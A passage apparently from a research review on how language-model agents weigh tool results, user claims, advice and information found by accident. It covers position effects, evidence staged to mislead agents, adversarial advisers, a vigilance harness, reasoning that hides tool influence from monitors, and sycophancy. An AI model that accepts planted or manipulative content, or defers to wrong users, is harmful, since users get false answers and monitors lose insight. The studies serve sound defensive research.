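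On August 13 Bronder repeated the main comparison, after registering in advance what would count as success. Claude adopted the wrong code in 7 of 24 trials with the tool result and in none of 24 with the assistant's statement. If the two versions were equally persuasive, a gap that large in favor of the tool would arise by chance about once in 200 attempts. The finding held up, but the rate for tool results had halved in four days. Bronder could not determine why, though it might have been chance, the new item names or an unseen change in Anthropic's service.

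The evidence so far that models give tool results more weight than plain text is weaker than it looks, because the comparison favored the tool result. The opening message had asked for a record, and only the tool result was one. The plain text was a statement from the assistant that gave no source and that nobody had requested.

The study of August 14 made the comparison fairer to plain text. The opening message now told the model that it would receive two records, one from the tool and one in ordinary text, and that it should inspect both. The last user turn contained the tool result, then the plain-text record with the same fields, then the question. In half of the trials, the tool result gave the wrong code for the target item and the plain-text record was about another item. In the other half, the two were swapped.

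Claude adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials with the tool result and in all 60 with plain text. Bronder had predicted that Claude would adopt it more often with the tool result, but that prediction failed his registered test.

Plain text was therefore as persuasive as possible once the task presented it as a record to consult. The assistant's statement in the earlier studies had probably failed because it was not presented as a record, and putting it in a tool message was only one way to give it that status. Bronder concludes that Claude responds to the overall way a claim is presented, and he no longer supports the idea that the tool format has an authority of its own.

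The result doesn't prove that the formats are equal, because plain text was already at 100% and the tool result could not exceed it. Anthropic's message rules also require the tool result to come first, so the plain text was closer to the question.

The larger limitation is that these results come from one model and one artificial task. Claude had no reason to suspect the records, and following them may have been the sensible way to complete the task. In a separate run with a reliable checking tool, Claude used the tool in all 144 trials and never gave a wrong code. The instructions also changed in that run, so it's unclear how much the tool helped. Still, the result suggests that Claude adopted unsupported codes more because it lacked alternatives than because it had a fixed faith in records.

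### How much comes from position, authority and tone

Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, separated the role of a message from its place in the prompt. The study compares system messages with user messages, not tool results, but a study of tool results needs the same method.

Ni tested one model, Qwen3.5-27B, on 300 multiple-choice questions about academic and professional subjects that it had answered correctly in all seven screening attempts. Ni then added a short note supporting the wrong option that the model was most inclined to choose. Some notes only stated the answer, for example "Note from another participant: The answer is B." Others also gave a persuasive but false argument.

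The note appeared at the end of the system message, at the top of the user message, or after the answer options. The first two places both come before the question, so a difference in wrong answers between them comes from the message's role. A difference between the last two comes from position, since both are in the user message. The table gives the share of wrong answers, averaged over notes from the session's organiser and from another participant.

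| Place of the note | Note alone | Note with a false argument |
|---|---|---|
| End of the system message | 11% | 62% |
| Top of the user message, before the question | 14% | 67% |
| After the answer options | 22% | 40% |

Without a note, the model was wrong 1% of the time. Moving a note from the system message to the top of the user message raised errors by 3.4 percentage points for a bare note and 5.6 points for a note with an argument. Position had larger effects, in opposite directions for the two kinds of note. A bare note caused the most errors when it came immediately before the model's answer, in line with the order effect that Li and colleagues found, while a note with an argument caused the most when it came before the question. Ni repeated the experiment with independently written prompts and found both patterns, though the one for bare notes was weaker.

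The note's named source and tone also affected the error rate. A note from the organiser or a named professor raised it about 10 percentage points more than one from another participant, and about 25 points more with the false argument included. The organiser and the professor had nearly the same effect. "The answer is B" caused an error rate 16 points higher than a version that began "I think the answer is probably B", and 27 points higher with the argument. Error rates ranged from 6.6% for a hesitant note from a participant, placed after the options, to 90% for a confident note from the organiser with a false argument, placed before the question.

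A tool result usually differs from a user's claim in both position and tone. Given the effects above, an experiment that compares the two without controlling for those differences could find a gap of tens of points that has nothing to do with the tool format.

Position might also explain a little of the contrast between search and arithmetic. An executor's output is a bare claim that arrives late, and bare claims did the most damage when they came late. Search results come with supporting text, and claims with supporting text did less damage when they came late. If the user's versions in Yang and colleagues' experiment came before the question, position would push both comparisons in the observed direction. But moving a bare note to the end added only about 8 to 11 points in Ni's experiment, far short of 38, and models differ widely in how readily they defer.

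### Changing only the label

In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) also kept the position fixed and changed only the authority of a statement's source. In each of their 450 tasks, a model had to choose an agent's next action, such as which tool to call and with what details. The prompt included a rule that current user requests and up-to-date records could settle the choice, but outside notes and old records could not.

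The researchers then added one statement to the prompt and labeled it either trusted and current or untrusted and external. They kept its wording and position the same under both labels. In one task, the right action was to exchange some items, but the added statement called for canceling the order.

Across five open-weight models, switching a statement's label changed the chosen action or detail in 5.4% of cases when the statement argued against the right choice, and in 1.7% when it supported the right choice. Most of the changes were sensible. When a misleading statement's label changed from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of choices went from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong.

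The models only partly discounted the untrusted source, although under the written rule its statement should have had no influence. They made errors in 6.7% of cases without the added statement, 12.2% with a misleading statement marked as trusted, and 9.5% with the same statement marked as untrusted. The untrusted label therefore prevented about half of the extra errors. Without the written rule, the label made less difference, with error rates of 15.9% for the trusted version and 14.9% for the untrusted one.

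The size of the effect depended heavily on the model. Switching the label on a misleading statement changed 0.8% of choices for Qwen3-4B and 15.0% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Both are small, and none of the five models tested is close to today's best.

The label in this experiment was a line of text, which Liao and colleagues note is only a stand-in for a real tool channel. The comparison is still useful because the words "untrusted" and "external" are a far more explicit signal than a message's role, yet they changed only a small share of actions. A tool message could still have a stronger effect than its role alone would suggest, because models see so many of them in training. Obeying commands in tool results is also different from believing facts in them, since a model can be good at refusing such commands and still accept false facts.

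### What the format does by itself

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing format alone. The researchers gave 15 open-weight models a description of someone's leanings, or raw material that revealed them, such as emails or browsing history. They then asked for help with a matter where those leanings might affect the answer, such as a county vote on resettling refugees. The description appeared word for word either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call that the researchers had written into the transcript.

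The models' answers followed the leanings 43% to 58% of the time in every condition, so presenting the text in a tool result instead of a user message changed the rate by at most 15 points on average, and possibly by much less. However, the material concerned preferences, and models may respond differently to factual claims, which can be false.

The format had a clearer effect on what the models wrote in their reasoning. When the material came from a tool, all 15 models were less likely to mention a decision to tailor the answer, by 8 to 77 points. Someone who monitors an agent by reading its reasoning could therefore underestimate how much tool results influence it, even if those results have no more influence than a user's message.

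These experiments suggest that the tool-result format itself has a small effect, and that the direction of the effect depends on the model. In Yang and colleagues' search comparison, the tool's average advantage over the user is only about one point even at the upper end of the statistical interval. Bronder's early gap disappeared when plain text had equal standing in the task. The arithmetic gap is the only large result still unexplained, and in that experiment the agent had written the program itself and been instructed to use it.

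No study has yet given models identical factual claims both as tool results and directly in the prompt while keeping the tool available in both cases, so some models could still trust tool results moderately more. But moving search results from tool messages into the prompt probably won't make a model more skeptical of them. In two of the six models that Yang and colleagues compared, moving the results under a "Context:" heading raised adoption of false answers, by 14.5 points in GPT-5.4-mini and 9.1 points in Muse. In Gemma 4 31B, the increase was 19.1 points.

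## Information offered on purpose and information come upon by accident

A claim that an agent finds usually differs from a user's claim in apparent intent as well as format. A user who writes "I believe it opened in 1932" about a bridge wants the model to take that year seriously. Someone who mentioned the bridge on a page about a library had no stake in what readers would conclude about the date. An agent might trust found claims more because nobody seems to have chosen them to influence it, and sometimes that would be good reasoning.

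### Why an accident can be better evidence than advice

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) write that listeners want true and relevant information, while speakers want to produce some effect on the listener and do best by saying whatever is most likely to produce it, whether or not it is true. The two often want the same thing, but not always. Sperber and colleagues argue that people can rely so heavily on one another's words only because they also have ways of guarding against being misled.

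On this account, a reliable informant must be both competent and benevolent, meaning that they have genuine information and intend to share it. Both can change with the topic and the circumstances. For example, one might trust Joan about Japanese prints in general, but less so when she is selling one. Listeners can also judge a claim by its content, whoever makes it. Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust, just as people walk calmly through a crowded street partly because everyone is watching where everyone else is going.

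People have much less reason to worry about motive when they come upon information by accident. Sperber and colleagues discuss an example from the philosopher Paul Grice in which someone either shows a seashell in their pocket or only says that it is there. A person who sees the shell doesn't have to trust anyone to believe it is there. A private note or an overheard remark falls in between, because the writer or speaker may be mistaken but wasn't trying to persuade the person who came across it.

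Suppose a person's private opinion on a yes-or-no question is right 90% of the time. Learning that they believe a claim raises its probability from 0.2 to 0.69, as in the earlier example. Now suppose that when the same person gives advice, they state the opposite of what they believe 30% of the time. Their advice is right only 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3), so it raises the probability to only about 0.33. The person knows just as much in both cases, so the difference is due entirely to their motives when giving advice.

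The loss disappears if the adviser is honest. Advice may then be the better evidence, since an adviser can check the facts and pick out what the listener needs, while a note written for another purpose may be careless or out of date. So it makes sense for an agent to prefer information found by accident only where advisers have some reason to mislead.

### People who overhear and people who spy

In 1962, the psychologists Elaine Walster and Leon Festinger tested this idea on people. They took students on a tour of an observation room and played them a recorded conversation, presented as live from next door, in which two graduate students played down the link between smoking and cancer. Some of the listeners believed the speakers knew they had an audience, and others believed they were overhearing them. A week later, the students filled in a health questionnaire that seemed unrelated to the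 tour. Those who believed they had overheard the conversation had changed their opinions more.

Brock and Becker (1965), in *Ineffectiveness of "overheard" counterpropaganda*, reported a case in which overhearing a message did not make it more persuasive. In the original result, Walster and Festinger showed that people give extra credit to a message that seems unintended, but they had arranged for the message to be heard, so a staged accident can earn that credit too.

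In *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, Watson and Morgan (2024) used a game to study why people in experiments so often make too little use of other people's answers, even when those answers would help them. Two players answered the same questions, one after the other. After making a first attempt, Player 2 saw either advice from Player 1 or Player 1's actual answer. Watson and Morgan called seeing the actual answer "spying". The payoffs were cooperative, competitive or neutral.

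Advice was least honest under competitive payoffs, and information from the other player had the least influence there. Player 2 usually chose spying over advice when given the choice. Spying was more influential than advice when players could not choose, but when they could, advice was more influential, whatever the payoffs. Watson and Morgan had not expected this. The minority who chose advice may have been the more trusting players. This kind of self-selection is a problem for any study in which subjects pick their own source, including studies of agents that decide when to search.

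### The same game with language models

In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet play a version of Watson and Morgan's game, with the same model as both players. Each picture contained blue and yellow circles, and the players had to give the number of blue circles minus the number of yellow ones. Player 1 saw 20 easy pictures. Player 2 saw 20 harder ones with the same answers, made a first guess, and then saw a number labeled either as advice or as a guess it had "peeked at". It could then revise its first guess.

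People had two seconds per picture, which kept them unsure. A time limit would not have this effect on a model, so Wu and colleagues cluttered the pictures with distracting shapes and rotated Player 2's copies. In the cooperative version, both players earned a dollar for each question that either of them got right. In the competitive version, only the player with more right answers earned anything. Each combination of model, payoff and prompting style had 30 runs.

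Wu and colleagues measured how far Player 2 moved from its first guess towards the number it saw, where 0 means no change and 1 means complete adoption. People moved 0.34 of the way after advice and 0.37 after spying, so they did prefer spied answers, but only slightly. A person who guessed 10 and then saw a 0 would on average end up at 6.6 after advice and 6.3 after spying.

Both models also changed their answers significantly less after advice than after spying. They changed them more when the payoffs were cooperative, and the payoffs affected the models more than they affect people. A second set of runs with squares, triangles and stars in other colors showed the same pattern.

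Having the models reason in writing before answering (chain of thought) increased the shifts in every condition. The average shift was above 0.6 in three of the four combinations of model and information type, far more than for people. Wu and colleagues see this as a sign that reasoning can inflate trust in what others say. But the human figures are a doubtful standard, because Watson and Morgan designed their game to study why people listen too little. GPT-4o's first guesses were right less than a fifth of the time and Claude's about two fifths, and Player 1 had the easier pictures. So a large move towards a spied answer could well have been the right choice, though a large move towards advice from a competitor is harder to defend.

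The instructions weaken this result as evidence about discovery, because they stated that advice "does not have to be honest" and that spying "always accurately tells you what the first player guessed". A model that moved further after spying was using this difference in reliability, and didn't need to infer that information found by accident is more trustworthy.

The spied and advised numbers could also differ. A spied number was Player 1's real guess, while the advice was whatever number Player 1 chose to send, which might be an implausible lie. Part of the gap may therefore come from the numbers rather than from how they were obtained. A stricter test would show the same number under both labels.

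### A model of motivated advice

The second experiment by Wu and colleagues used only deliberate advice, and asked whether models discount it by the right amount. For a standard they took a mathematical model of how a listener should reason about a speaker's intentions and incentives, which *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* also tests on people. The speaker in this model cares about a mixture of two rewards:

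joint reward = λ × (listener's reward) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's reward)

λ measures the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for a speaker who cares only about themselves to 1 for one who cares only about the listener. Speakers usually, but not always, say whatever leads to the highest joint reward. The listener evaluates a recommendation by comparing how likely this speaker would have been to make it if the product were good with how likely if it were bad.

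Suppose a credit card is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to the listener, and the speaker gets a referral bonus worth 0.5. Saying nothing is worth 0 to both. For a speaker with λ = 0.8, the joint reward is 0.9 for recommending a good card and −0.7 for recommending a bad one. With a moderate amount of randomness in the speaker's choices (a setting of 3 in the model), the speaker recommends good cards 94% of the time and bad ones 11% of the time. A recommendation therefore raises the probability that the card is good from 0.5 to 0.90.

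A speaker with λ = 0.2 gets a reward of 0.6 for recommending a good card and 0.2 for recommending a bad one. Both are positive because the bonus outweighs the listener's loss. This speaker recommends good cards 86% of the time and bad ones 65% of the time, so the same words now raise the probability that the card is good only to 0.57.

Wu and colleagues tested ten models with scenarios from finance, real estate and medicine. In the credit card scenario, a romantic partner, close friend, neighbor or stranger recommended a product. The recommender would receive a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Each model rated how good the product was. In separate conversations, it rated how much each character cared about the listener and how attractive each bonus was. The researchers put those two ratings into the formula and checked how closely its predictions matched the product ratings.

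The correlations were 0.91 for GPT-4o, 0.88 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.79 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three small models scored between 0.29 and 0.61. Models trained to reason at length did worse than the four large ones, at about 0.7 for OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when it received the recommendation itself, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received one, which is the more common job for an assistant.

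A high correlation shows that a model's product ratings are consistent with its opinions of the speakers. Those opinions could still be wrong. For example, a model that trusted strangers completely could score well if its ratings followed from that trust.

### Real advertisements

The consistency mostly disappeared with real material. In their third experiment, Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos and removed the brand names. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B rated the product's quality, how much the channel benefited from the deal and how much it cared about its viewers. Across 12 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation with the formula ranged from −0.01 to 0.19.

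Adding a one-sentence instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised all 12 correlations, most of them significantly, but the highest was still only 0.31. The models generally followed the formula more closely on the shortest quarter of the transcripts than on the longest. Wu and colleagues conclude that details in longer texts distract models from the speaker's motives.

Some of the drop may have occurred because incentives varied less in this set. Every speaker was a paid promoter, whereas the bonuses in the credit card scenario ranged from nothing to $1,000. When incentives vary less, they can explain less of the variation in ratings, even for a careful judge. The models may also have considered how much the speaker knew about the product, which the formula leaves out.

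*Beyond Skepticism* by Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) looks like a replication in a classroom setting, but it can't count as independent support because some of its figures match earlier results too closely. In the study, a teacher either corrects a student's translation or accidentally reveals their own. In the cooperative version without written reasoning, GPT-4o's confidence shifted by 0.28 after a correction and 0.41 after an accidental reveal. The study also reports that prompts built around the teacher's intentions improve on ordinary ones. But all 30 of its correlations for ten models judging language tutors match, to the third decimal place, those that Wu and colleagues published for credit cards, real estate and medicine. Its figures for GPT-4o and Claude on real teaching material also match the YouTube figures. New experiments on different material would not produce the same numbers.

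### Newer agents and their advisers

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both date from 2024. Studies of 2026 models suggest that models have become better at judging sources, or at least that they readily show this ability when researchers ask for it, but that they often fail to use it when they act.

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six recent models tasks with a hidden danger. The agent had to find a safe download among malicious websites, choose the best of several online listings when one was a scam, or pick the one code change that fixed a security flaw. A second model, GPT-5, sent the agent suggestions. The agent knew these came from an outside adviser but not whether the adviser wanted it to succeed.

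Without advice, the models solved 67% to 74% of the tasks on average. Helpful advice raised the overall rate by 20 percentage points, to 91%, and harmful advice lowered it by 41 points. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points in the website task but only 10 in the coding task. The figures for single models are rough because there were only four website tasks and ten of each of the others. A model's success rate without advice did not significantly predict how well it resisted harmful advice.

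The agents could often tell good advice from bad. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate the suggested action from −1 to 1, their ratings averaged 0.54 for helpful advice and −0.47 for harmful advice. The researchers attribute the failures to naive trust, since the models could evaluate a suggestion but tended to follow it without doing so. Warning the agents that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18 of the 41 lost points.

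A more elaborate remedy, called a vigilance harness, recovered 36 points by keeping the adviser's words away from the agent's own judgment. One query extracts the action that the adviser recommends. Another rates that action with the advice hidden, and a third chooses an action as if there were no adviser. The harness keeps a running estimate of the adviser's usefulness, which starts at 0.5 and changes with each rating. It follows the advice over the agent's own choice only if this estimate is higher than the agent's usual success rate.

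That protection can also make an agent ignore helpful suggestions. With the settings Robinson and colleagues used, one suggestion with a positive rating v moves the estimate from 0.5 to 0.5 + v²/4. A typical helpful suggestion, rated 0.54, moves it only to 0.57. An agent that normally succeeds 70% of the time would therefore ignore that suggestion. In a task with a single decision, a suggestion would need a rating of about 0.9 for the agent to follow it. With a helpful adviser, the harness lowered performance by 17 points and the simple warning lowered it by 16.

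Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, studied competence, the other half of vigilance, and found a similar gap between knowing which source is more competent and using that knowledge. Two sources disagreed, and each had a record of earlier reports that had proved right or wrong. In separate requests, 13 models identified the source with the better record and chose which answer to support. The researchers then swapped the two records and changed nothing else. These are six of the results.

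| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

All six models could identify which source had been more reliable, but GPT-6 Sol changed its choice every time the sources' track records were swapped, while Qwen3.8-27B never did. The choices had no single correct answer, and the models may have based them on other factors. GPT-5.4, for example, responded strongly to whether reports came from independent observations. But past accuracy is among the best evidence of competence, so giving it no weight is hard to justify. This behavior can change. In two other Qwen models of the same size, an explicit principle for weighing evidence raised the effect of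 the swap by 39 and 47 points.

None of this work varies whether information seems accidental. The adviser in *Under the Influence* always sends labeled suggestions, and the sources in *What Counts as Evidence?* all make reports. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) also studies vigilance, but towards users who press a model to change its answer.

### When someone arranges the accident

The case for trusting information found by accident depends on nobody having planted it. The game that Wu and colleagues used guaranteed this. Player 1's instructions mentioned advice but not spying, so Player 1 had no reason to falsify its real guesses, and Player 2's instructions ruled out any error in what it saw. An agent on the open web has no such guarantee, and anyone who knows that agents trust information they find by accident has a reason to plant some.

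Even occasional planting is enough to remove the advantage of information found by accident. In the earlier calculation, a private opinion was right 90% of the time and advice 66%. Suppose that some of the opinions an agent seems to find by accident were planted, and that the planted ones are always false. Once planted opinions make up about 27% of the total, only 66% of these apparent finds are right, so an agent that can't tell which were planted should trust them no more than the advice.

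Much of what agents find was written to reach whoever came across it. A product page that turns up in a search is a sales pitch, and the agent's decision to search doesn't change why the seller wrote it. The YouTube segments are similar, since they address whoever happens to be watching. Facts that a page mentions in passing, like the bridge's opening date on the library page, are better examples of accidental information. An agent that treated everything in a tool result as unintended would be wrongly assuming that because it didn't plan to find a claim, the author didn't plan to spread it.

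*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of staged evidence. Agents saw social media posts made up of true fragments, selected and arranged so that a reader would probably infer a rumor the fragments did not establish. No post stated the rumor as a fact. Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumors, often after expressing high confidence in their reading of the posts. Acceptance stayed above 50% when several agents voted or when another model reviewed their reports along with the posts.

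This resembles discovery more closely than a planted answer in a search result does, because the agent supplies the last step itself. Checking each post for truth would not have helped, since the posts were true. But the agents were asked directly whether the posts supported a particular rumor, which may have raised the acceptance rates. Hu and colleagues also did not compare these arranged posts with a plain assertion of the same rumor from someone with an obvious motive, so their results show that agents can fall for staged evidence, but not that it persuades them more than being told.

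No experiment has yet made that comparison with evidence staged to look accidental. Such an experiment would need to put the same false claim in three versions of one task. In the first, an interested party tells the agent the claim. In the second, the agent finds the claim in that party's private notes while looking for something else. The third is the same as the second, except for signs that the party expected the agent to read the notes. A vigilant agent would trust the claim more in the second version than in the first, but no more in the third than in the first.

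## Deference to the user when other evidence is present

Most users don't want to mislead their own agent, but they are sometimes wrong, and an agent that has looked something up may then have a record that contradicts them. Researchers disagree about why models defer to users, and their explanations predict different things about whether the agent will trust the user or the record.

### Two accounts of sycophancy

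Many researchers attribute sycophancy to training that rewards models for winning approval. Developers tune chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. According to the review in *Not One Belief* (2026), Perez and colleagues found that sycophancy grows with this training, and Sharma and colleagues traced it partly to human judgments that reward agreement. But according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), it is often unclear whether the increase comes from the learned reward, the method of optimizing for it, or both.

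Shapira and colleagues think this account puts too much emphasis on the user. Models revise their answers when a conversation contains new information, which is usually good, and a user's belief is one more piece of information. On this updating account, a model that gives in to a mistaken user has given a weakly supported claim too much weight, and might do the same with a weak claim from anyone else. The two accounts are partly compatible, since training that rewards agreement could have led models to overweight what users say. Shapira was also the lead author of *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

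Suppose a user believes that the Alder Street bridge opened in 1932, and the agent's search returns 1934. On the approval account, the search result can inform the model, but the user's belief also influences it for reasons unrelated to evidence. The agent should therefore lean towards 1932, especially if the user will read the answer. On the updating account, it should lean towards whichever year looks better supported, normally the one it looked up, regardless of who will read the answer. The updating account also implies that a model that has learned to resist users may, as an unwelcome side effect, become less willing to believe its search results.

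### The same wrong answer from different sources

Shapira and colleagues tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly and added one sentence supporting a wrong option. To make an error more likely, they chose the wrong option that another model, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked as most plausible.

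The sentence credited the wrong answer to the user ("I believe the answer is"), to someone the user had asked, to an expert such as a professor, to a textbook or other reference work, or to several independent sources. Every kind of source swayed the models, but apparently credible sources did so far more often than the user's own belief.

The user had more influence than a third person without credentials. This could be some remaining approval-seeking, but it could also be ordinary caution about hearsay, because a user who writes "I asked someone else, and they said the answer was C" hasn't said they agree.

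Models also adopted a source's wrong answer more often when the prompt said the source was more accurate. The same patterns held when the model answered first and was then shown the claim after the words "Are you sure?"

The lookup tool was among the most persuasive sources, but most models shifted toward its answer nearly as much when the user only reported that the tool had returned it. Most of the tool's influence therefore came from attributing the answer to a lookup, and only a little from the model receiving it through a tool call. A careful agent might have trusted the user's report less than a direct result, because a user can misread a result or invent one.

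Each prompt set the user against another source by giving them different wrong answers, for example "A university professor says the answer is B. I believe the answer is D." The researchers also swapped the answers between the two and varied the order. When models changed their answer, they sided more often with the source that seemed more trustworthy, in many cases by a large margin. This preference was stronger than the slight general preference for documents over users, probably because these sources had credentials.

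The researchers also varied who would read the answer. The model learned either that the user would see its answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief shifted answers by about the same amount in both conditions.

Models that ignored the information about their audience would have produced the same result. So the researchers asked the models who would receive the answer, and gave them a second decision in which the audience mattered. In one version, choosing RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while SAFE always earned 0.4. These checks confirmed that the models knew who their audience was and could use that information.

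The audience test is good evidence against the idea that models agree with users only when users are watching. It is weaker evidence about where the behavior came from, since a habit rewarded in training could persist when no user is watching. The instructions in both conditions also stated that only factual correctness would count towards the score, which may have removed the incentive that the approval account relies on.

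### Less sycophancy, less learning

In a further comparison, half of the questions were ones the model had answered wrongly, and the user or source gave the correct answer to these. The other half worked as before. The table shows how often two of the models adopted the answer they were given.

| Model | From the user | From a credible source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

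Opus 5 would look much better than Sonnet 5 on a test of sycophancy alone. But it also rejected most of the information it got from experts, textbooks and tools, including corrections it needed. Sonnet 5 accepted nearly everything from credible sources and most of what users said without support. It distinguished more between the two, with a gap of 20 percentage points compared with 6 for Opus 5. A good agent would accept few unsupported user claims (first column) and most information from credible sources (second column), and neither model comes close to doing both.

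Opus 5 might be more confident in its own answers, which would make it harder for anyone to sway. Shapira and colleagues therefore also compared each model with itself. They added instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user, and on open-weight models they also tried adjusting the model's internal activity directly. These changes made the models less likely to adopt claims from credible sources as well as from users. The two drops were strongly correlated, at 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open-weight ones.

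Shared behavior need not mean shared machinery, so they also altered two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each model they collected 512 cases in which it had given in to an unsupported user. They then looked for weights (another name for parameters) that made giving in more likely. If ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability of a response, setting a weight w to zero changes ℓ by approximately

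−w × ∂ℓ/∂w

where ∂ℓ/∂w is the rate at which ℓ changes as the weight grows. A large positive value, averaged over the 512 cases, means that removing the weight should make giving in less likely. The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, and set the 1,000 highest-scoring others to zero. That is about one in ten million of the weights they could have chosen. No source other than the user appeared in the examples behind this selection.

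The first row of the table below shows how often the models gave in to a user on new questions with the same wording. The other rows show how much a claim raised the log-odds of the answer it named.

| Measure | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave in to the user | 57.4% | 37.5% | 51.3% | 29.4% |
| User's correct claim | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
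| Reliable source's correct claim | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |
| User's wrong claim | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source's wrong claim | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |

In Llama, removing weights chosen only to reduce sycophancy more than halved the effect of a reliable source's correction. Removing random weights of similar size left sycophancy almost unchanged. The altered models scored close to the originals on general tests and could still learn made-up labels from a few examples. The damage was therefore fairly specific to accepting claims about the answer.

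When the researchers repeated the selection using only cases of belief in reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as before, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with fresh examples. So the models may have a mechanism that responds to users in particular. The experiment used small models from 2024, and nobody has tried it on a frontier model.

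The altered models did not consistently become less flattering about users' work or less likely to validate their moral views. The updating account therefore applies to factual questions, but the approval account may still explain flattery better.

### How the user puts it

If models treat a user's claim as evidence, wording that suggests how well supported the claim is should matter. If they seek approval, wording that raises the social stakes should matter more. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested both kinds of wording on 14 open-weight models. They asked 42,608 short-answer factual questions, each on its own, with a correct user opinion, and with an incorrect one. They worded the opinions in 21 ways, varying the user's confidence, expertise and relation to the model, among other things.

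Averaged across topics, a user's incorrect opinion turned 19.5% of right answers into wrong ones, and a correct opinion turned 52.8% of wrong answers into right ones. Models were easier to mislead where they knew less. On geography, incorrect opinions overturned 43% of right answers to the hardest questions but only 11% of right answers to the easiest, which is roughly what one would expect if models rely on others more when unsure. Larger models resisted incorrect opinions better but were no better at correcting their own errors when the user's opinion was also wrong.

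The social cues had little effect. The user's influence differed by at most 2 percentage points between "I will be evaluating your response" and "I always trust AI expertise." Accuracy also differed by at most 2 points between "Do not let me down with a wrong answer" and a message that accuracy wasn't essential. This is some evidence against the approval account, although a user who asks not to be let down with a wrong answer is also asking for accuracy.

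Some results don't fit the updating account neatly either. As it predicts, hedged opinions were the least persuasive. But users who called themselves experts had hardly more influence than users who denied any expertise, while "An expert in this area said" was among the most persuasive wordings and lowered accuracy by 16 points when the opinion was wrong. A model may be right to discount a user's claim to expertise because anyone can type one, but the same reason applies to a claim that an expert said something.

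The largest effect came from a user who wrote "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When the opinion was incorrect, accuracy fell by 29 points, to 28%, compared with giving no opinion. This is weak evidence of deference because the question can be taken as a request to repeat the view that "we" have just stated. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may turn the task into continuing a scenario.

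*Not One Belief* separates the effect of the user's disagreement from the effect of the answer the user names. For short factual answers, almost all of the effect came from the named answer. This also favors the updating account, because disagreement without a named answer gives a model a reason to placate the user but little evidence to update on.

### Telling a correction from an error

A model that changes its answer after a user objects may be doing the right thing. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts a response as sycophantic only if the user expresses a view, the model moves towards it, and the model sacrifices accuracy or independent judgment in doing so. A model that changes its answer in light of new evidence can meet the first two conditions without meeting the third. Counting how often a model gives in therefore can't distinguish sycophancy from a justified change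 of answer.

*Correction or Manipulation?* separates them with signal detection theory, a method for studying yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. The researchers collected up to 150 questions that a model consistently got right and up to 150 that it consistently got wrong. A simulated user then argued for a wrong answer to the first group and the right answer to the second, with the same phrases in both. H is the share of cases in which the model conceded to a user who was right, and F is the share in which it conceded to one who was wrong. Two measures follow:

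d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the model distinguishes better between users who are right and users who are wrong. A negative c means it gives in easily to both.

For example, an agent that concedes to 84% of users who are right and 31% of users who are wrong has a d′ of about 1.5. An agent that concedes to 50% and 7% of these groups has about the same d′. The second agent looks far less sycophantic because it concedes less often to both groups, but it is no better at telling valid corrections from invalid ones.

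The study covered seven models, and the ranges below span its different kinds of pressure.

| Model | Conceded when the user was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro | At most 25% | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Ministral 3 (3B, 8B and 14B) | 53% to 81% | Below 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% to 97% | Below 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% to 100% | Too close to the ceiling to estimate |

All the models except the GPT-6 pair conceded to at least 79% of users who were right, so a test of willingness to accept corrections would have given good scores to the models that were worst at telling right users from wrong ones. Pressure from the user affected every model. Llama abandoned a right answer in 4% of cases when the user only asked it to double-check.

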